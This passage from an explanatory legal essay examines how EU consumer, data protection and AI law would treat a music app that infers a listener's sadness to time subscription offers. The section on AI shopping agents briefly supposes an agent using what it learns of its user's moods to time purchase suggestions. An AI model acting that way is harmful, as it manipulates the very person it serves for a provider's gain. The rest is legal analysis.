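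Bereavement would probably meet this test, but an ordinary bad evening would not. The binding text may turn out narrower here than the non-binding guidance, which treated vulnerability as situational without requiring the situation to be grave. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough". She argues that exhaustion, loneliness, money worries or emotional distress can all change how people respond to commercial pressure. She is right about that, but the law needs some threshold, for the reason given above, and the proposal at least puts one in the text.

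### Personalised advertising and prices

The Commission came close to proposing a rule on emotional targeting. Its 2025 consultation, which Lewis Silkin (2025) summarised, gave advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states" as an example of a problem. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment still included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. But as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, Article 12, the proposed rule on personalised advertising, does not include this ban.

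Article 12 would instead forbid traders to aim profile-based advertising at anyone they are reasonably certain is a minor, or to build such advertising on special categories of data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. The man is an adult, so the prohibition would apply to him only if a label of "sad" counts as health data, which is a question for data protection law.

Article 13 would ban personalised prices where they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The music app charged its normal price, so the article would not apply to it. The article probably would not apply to the travel site either, because anxiety about getting a ticket is unlikely to be serious enough to make a customer vulnerable.

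Under the requirement of reasonable certainty, traders would not have to process extra data to find out whether someone is vulnerable. This is sensible, since the law would otherwise require them to spy on customers. But a company that already infers moods could argue that its inferences are too unreliable to count as knowledge, citing, for example, the high error rates that Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga report for face classifiers. The company might therefore avoid liability while still profiting from those inferences.

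### Manipulative interfaces and addictive design

Article 10 would be the regulator's best chance against the music app. It would forbid any trader to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under the UCPD or the GDPR. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that Article 10 would close that gap.

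Choosing when an offer appears is arguably part of operating an interface. The regulator would still have to show that the timing manipulates people or materially distorts their behaviour, so courts would have to decide where persuasion ends. But a breach of the new digital rules would be unfair in itself, so the regulator would not have to prove separately that the company had fallen short of professional diligence.

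The blacklist would be no more useful than it is now. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, it would have 62 entries, ten of them on dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or push people into choices. One covers presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, which plays on guilt or embarrassment. Like the entry about the trader's livelihood, it bans something an inspector can see on the screen. The Commission could add digital practices to the list without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues approve of this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. If regulators found that mood-timed selling was common and harmful, this would be the quickest way to ban it, provided someone could define it.

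The proposal would also confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, the kind of choice that unfair practices law protects. So if the company chose sad songs to keep the man listening until the offer appeared, a regulator could challenge the playlist as well as the sale. In the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (May 2026) argued that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. This applies Hanson and Kysar's argument about incentives to attention instead of purchases.

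Article 17 would mostly require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. People who answer such consultations are not a representative sample, so the figure is weak evidence of what consumers in general want. Her comparison with cookie banners is stronger, because they also gave people a choice in theory, but companies made it hard to exercise.

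Her criticism fits the music app particularly well. An off switch helps people who know that a feature is affecting them and feel able to do something about it, so relying on one again assumes an informed and rational consumer. The man would have to find the setting in the middle of a bad night.

### AI agents that buy for people

Article 26 of the proposal covers software that can conclude contracts for its user. The law firm William Fry explains in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that a consumer would have to choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet certain criteria, or none. If the software's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the software would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer had chosen.

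If the man had told such an agent in the morning to buy subscriptions only below a certain price, his mood at midnight would not affect the purchase. Posner had this arrangement in mind when he argued that people can plan around their own tempers, and software would make it easier. But an agent that talks to its user also gathers information about his moods, and could use it to time a purchase suggestion. The disclosure rule adds little if the provider is openly selling its own product and so has no conflict of interest to disclose. A companion chatbot that recommends products but cannot conclude contracts would fall outside Article 26, though the general rules would still apply to it.

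The proposal was not yet law in mid-November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not yet taken positions on it, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Until then, the UCPD governs the music app. Parliament could still restore the ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. But under the proposed definition of vulnerability, even that ban would protect the man only if his sadness was serious enough to impair his judgement and the company knew it.

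## Data protection, consent and the case for banning some uses

Consumer law mostly concerns the offer the man received. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of information about identifiable people, applies earlier, when the company records what he plays and labels him sad. A data protection authority can therefore act before anyone buys anything, and does not have to prove that the offer's timing caused a sale.

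### Whether a mood label is personal data

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The company knows who the man is from his account and card details, and it stores the label with his account. According to the Article 29 Working Party, the former body of EU data protection authorities, information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its result. The label relates to him in all three ways, because it describes him, helps the company decide how to treat him and changes what he sees. It would still be personal data if it were wrong about his mood, since personal data do not have to be accurate.

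Systems that never identify anyone are harder to classify. McStay (2020) examined the privacy implications of such systems, and Clifford doubts whether the GDPR covers a public screen that reads several faces and stores nothing. The music app raises a smaller version of the same problem. The company may learn from thousands of accounts that people who play slow songs after midnight buy more subscriptions. That rule describes nobody in particular, so the man has little say over it, even though his data helped to produce it. The GDPR protects him again only when the company applies the rule to him.

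### Health, biometrics and the special categories

The GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data, including health data and some biometric data, unless an exception applies. For advertising, the only realistic exception is the person's explicit consent.

Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour that software has processed into a form that can uniquely identify the person or confirm their identity. A photograph of a fingerprint does not count as biometric data until software extracts the pattern. The prohibition covers only biometric data processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. Using a camera to guess someone's mood from their smile has a different purpose, so on a literal reading the prohibition does not cover it.

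Clifford prefers a wider reading, which also covers systems that uniquely identify someone only as a by-product, as a smartwatch might when it tracks its owner's mood. He points out that the other special categories depend on the nature of the data, not on the company's purpose. But that difference also counts against his reading, because the legislators added the words about purpose to this category alone. He admits that the narrower reading may be correct.

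Neither reading helps the man, because a list of songs doesn't measure his body or uniquely identify him. The list can still be commercially useful. According to Gulf News' *The monetisation of our souls*, Spotify has expanded its data analysis to help marketers match advertisements to listeners' moods.

The man has a better chance with health data. In 2003 the EU Court of Justice held that a web page mentioning a woman's injured foot contained health data, and that the term must have a wide meaning. In an example closer to the music app, the Working Party later said that "sad" posts on a social network are not health data in themselves, but become so if a company analyses them to find out whether the user has depression, even if its conclusion is wrong.

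Clifford asks whether a snapshot of someone's mood, taken only for advertising, would also count, and finds no clear answer. The Court has since interpreted the special categories broadly. In 2022 it accepted that a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards has warned that if courts go much further, the special categories could cover almost everything.

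Because sadness is not an illness, a label of "sad tonight" that the company deletes by morning probably isn't health data. A record of three weeks of low mood and late nights comes much closer, because it could suggest depression. The company needs only the short-lived label to time an offer, so it might avoid the GDPR's stricter rules for health data by keeping nothing else.

### Which legal ground applies

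Even ordinary personal data require a legal ground. A business would normally rely on contract, legitimate interests or consent.

The contract ground covers only processing that is necessary to perform the contract. The company has to know which song the man chose in order to play it, but it can supply music without knowing that he is sad. The Court took a similarly strict approach in *Meta Platforms* (2023), where it doubted that a social network needed to personalise content to provide its service.

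A company can rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, provided that the person's own interests do not outweigh them. Selling subscriptions can be a legitimate interest. But in *Meta Platforms*, the Court held that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent. The music company's case is somewhat better because it uses only its own records, while Meta had also collected data from other websites and apps. Still, few listeners would expect an app to look for sadness in order to sell to them. The man could also object to direct marketing at any time, and the company would have to stop, but he would first have to know what it was doing.

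A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for the service. Clifford identifies a possible gap. Because the directive protects the device, a company might argue that it needs consent only to collect the information, and can rely on legitimate interests to use it once it is on the company's servers. A streaming service may not need this argument, since it can record which songs it sends without reading anything from the phone.

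Consent is the safest legal ground, but the company does not have it. Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The German regulator, BfDI, explained in *CJEU strengthens Online Declaration of Consent with Regard to Data Protection Law* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not enough. The man accepted a notice about "personalised" offers that did not mention mood, so his consent was neither specific nor informed. On these facts, the company probably broke the GDPR.

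### When automated decisions need explicit consent

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when software alone makes a decision that affects a person legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has given explicit consent. A company can't rely on the contract exception if the decision uses special categories of data.

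In his chapter for Edwards and colleagues, Clifford suggests that commercial emotion detection may always require explicit consent, which probably goes too far. The Working Party accepted that targeted advertising can sometimes fall under Article 22, depending on how intrusive the profiling is, what people expect, how the advertisement reaches them and whether the company uses knowledge of a vulnerability. Knowingly targeting bereaved people might qualify. But a subscription offer at the normal price, which the man can dismiss, is unlikely to affect him as much as a refused loan would. The travel site that charges anxious customers more is a stronger candidate, particularly if the price stops someone from travelling.

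### Why Clifford doubts consent

The music company could fix its consent problem by telling users, on a single screen, that it estimates their moods from their listening and asking whether it may use the estimates to time offers. If the man agreed, the GDPR would permit much of what Clifford objects to.

Clifford's main doubt about consent is that it relies on people's ability to judge what they are agreeing to, which emotional targeting may impair. The man may decide about his data months before he decides about the subscription, when he can't foresee what mood he will be in for the later decision.

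Emotion can also affect the decision to share data. Clifford cites the scholar Luke Stark's idea of "data myopia", in which each act of sharing feels harmless, so people don't feel the danger of the profile that companies build from them all. The two decisions can reinforce each other, because a company that knows someone's moods can choose a good moment to ask for more data. The music app, for example, could show its consent screen after midnight.

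Consent had problems long before emotional AI, because people face long privacy policies and constant requests and tend to leave default settings alone. Durovic and Lech argue in *A Consumer Law Perspective on the Commercialization of Data* that automated decision-making casts doubt on consent and autonomy as foundations of EU consumer law, and they criticise the EU's 2018 reform package for still relying on them.

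Clifford has stronger support for these ordinary failures than for the claim that a passing mood impairs a decision about data. A calm person who is asked a clear question may be quite capable of answering it. The emotional problem is most serious when a company times or designs its request to exploit a mood, and an authority could treat consent obtained this way as invalid.

### Unfair terms and data as the price

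Companies usually write the consent text in advance, and users can only accept or refuse it. According to a recital in the GDPR (an explanatory passage that precedes the binding rules), such text should not contain unfair terms. The recital refers to the 1993 Unfair Terms Directive, under which a term the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. In *Pre-formulated Declarations of Data Subject Consent* (2019), Clifford, Graef and Valcke examined how these laws fit together.

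The directive could also protect the man, because a court might refuse to enforce a clause about mood-timed offers even though he had accepted it. But courts can't use the directive to review the main subject of a contract or whether the price is adequate, as long as those terms are in plain language. If the man gives his data in exchange for the free version, the company could argue that the mood clause is part of the price and therefore exempt from review.

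Clifford thinks this reading is unlikely to succeed, because the GDPR protects a fundamental right and separates consent from other contractual matters. The question was still open when he wrote. In a case about WhatsApp's changed terms, the Italian competition authority had rejected the company's argument that personal data could not be payment. The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 later gave rights to consumers who provide data instead of money, though according to its recitals, personal data are not a commodity.

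Clifford suggests treating the company's privacy promises as part of the contract while keeping consent separate, so that the user can withdraw it. The user would then never be giving data in exchange for the service. In any case, the music company could not use the exemption with its present notice, because "personalise" does not plainly describe selling to people when they are sad. The exemption would mainly help companies that had been open about what they were doing.

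Clifford and colleagues also explore whether competition law can help show when a company is too powerful for consent to be freely given. The Court has since held in *Meta Platforms* that a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but that its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether it has. Market power is less likely to undermine the consent given to a small music service with many rivals.

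### Prohibiting some purposes in advance

Since consent may fail and courts judge unfair practices only afterwards, Clifford proposes in his thesis that the EU prohibit some commercial uses of emotion detection in advance. His legal route has four steps:

1. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, companies may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes.
2. A purpose that another law forbids is not legitimate, so no legal ground, including consent, can make the processing lawful.
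3. The EU can add a use of emotion detection to the consumer-law blacklist of practices that are always unfair.
4. That use then becomes an illegitimate purpose under the GDPR, and companies may not process personal data for it.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is sound. In its 2013 opinion, the Working Party also took "legitimate" to mean compliance with the law in general, not just with data protection law. This route also adds to an ordinary consumer-law ban, because a data protection authority could inspect the company's servers and stop the processing before any offer went out. That matters because the man has no reason to complain.

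The ban would have to come from the EU. National governments can't add to the blacklist, and in *Breyer* (2016) the Court held that they can't decide in advance the outcome of balancing legitimate interests for a whole category of data. Clifford gives the example of Cayla, an internet-connected doll that the German telecoms regulator banned under a national law against secret recording, but which remained on sale in several other member states. He thinks banning the underlying practice would be more effective than banning one product at a time.

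Specifying which uses to ban is harder, and Clifford does not draw up a full list. He would not allow companies to target vulnerable teenagers, use "super cookies" designed to last permanently or manipulate people through dark patterns. He also thinks the EU should have blacklisted at least some personalised pricing, instead of permitting it as long as the seller discloses it.

In the case of the music app, the EU might ban companies from timing offers based on a consumer's inferred emotional state. That would protect the man, but it would also stop a meditation app from suggesting a paid course to a stressed user who would welcome it. A ban limited to harmful or manipulative uses would allow the meditation app's suggestion, but courts would then have to decide case by case what is manipulative, which the blacklist is meant to avoid.

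The obvious objection to a ban is that it is paternalistic, because some people may like offers that suit their mood and would be prevented from agreeing to them. Clifford replies that intervention should be cautious and should protect the conditions in which people choose, without deciding what is good for them. He also accepts that any ban must be proportionate, because companies have rights to commercial expression and to conduct a business.

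This is a good reply in the man's case. A ban would restrict what the company may do with its knowledge of him, and he could still buy a subscription at midnight if he went looking for one. The reply is less convincing for someone who understood the practice and agreed to it on a calm morning. To justify overriding that person's decision, Clifford would need evidence that clear and well-timed consent also fails, or that the practice harms people who haven't agreed to it. His prediction about society as a whole points towards the second justification but is not evidence for it.

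### What the AI Act covers

Since Clifford wrote the thesis, the EU has banned some uses of AI. The bans in its AI Act of 2024 have applied since February 2025, and three are relevant here.

The first prohibition covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This resembles the test in unfair practices law, but the resulting decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Buying a year's subscription at the normal price is unlikely to meet that requirement. The second prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, but not low mood. It has the same harm requirement. The third prohibits emotion inference in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, so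 it does not protect a man listening to music at home.

Elsewhere, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. This duty would help the man, who did not know why the offer appeared, but it almost certainly doesn't apply to the music app, because the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's, since the data need not allow unique identification. It can cover a smile caught on camera even if the person can't be identified, but not a record of which songs someone played.

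The Commission's 2025 guidelines make a similar distinction for writing, treating software that infers emotion from how someone types as using biometric data, but not software that infers it from the words. This makes little sense from the user's point of view, since the words may reveal far more. Pereira and Rodrigues (2025), in *Emotion Recognition Technology and Fundamental Rights*, note that EU legislation on these technologies has not always been written with entertainment platforms specifically in mind.

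In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to simplify the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would be postponed, but not the three bans or the duty to inform people about emotion recognition. The GDPR's definition of personal data would be narrowed, so that information would not be personal data for a company that could not identify the person. That could affect billboards that do not identify the people who see them, but not the music company, which knows who its customer is. The Commission also proposed to make it easier for companies to use the contract exception in Article 22, which would make no difference to an offer too minor for the article to cover.

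### The 2024 book's defence of control

The AI Act does not cover the man's case, so he still depends largely on the GDPR and on his own control over his data. Clifford's *Data Protection Law and Emotion* (2024) gives a qualified defence of that control. According to LSE's summary, he accepts that people often can't act in their own best interests as "data subjects", the GDPR's term for the people the data describe, and that their decisions can harm others. Data protection law has these limitations built in because it relies on consent and individual rights. But he argues that the law's effectiveness is often harder to judge than its critics suggest.

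Such caution is reasonable because critics can count the consent boxes that people click without reading, but it is much harder to count the uses of data that companies abandoned on legal advice. Those who defend the law also need evidence that it works, and this uncertainty does not provide it.

The book also distinguishes the value of control as an idea from the difficulty of giving people control in practice. IViR's *Book talk*, which announced an October 2024 event, describes the book as "defending the role of individuals". The music app example suggests why the idea might matter even when control works badly. If the man has a claim to control the use of his data, the company has to justify using his sadness even if he likes his subscription. Without that claim, he could object only by showing that the use had harmed him.

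The book complements the thesis more than it revises it. In the thesis, Clifford already defended the law's reliance on individual choice and wanted prohibitions to supplement data protection. The book shifts the emphasis from the gaps that prohibitions might fill to the remaining value of individual control. The two positions are compatible because the EU could ban the worst uses of people's emotions and let individuals decide about the rest.
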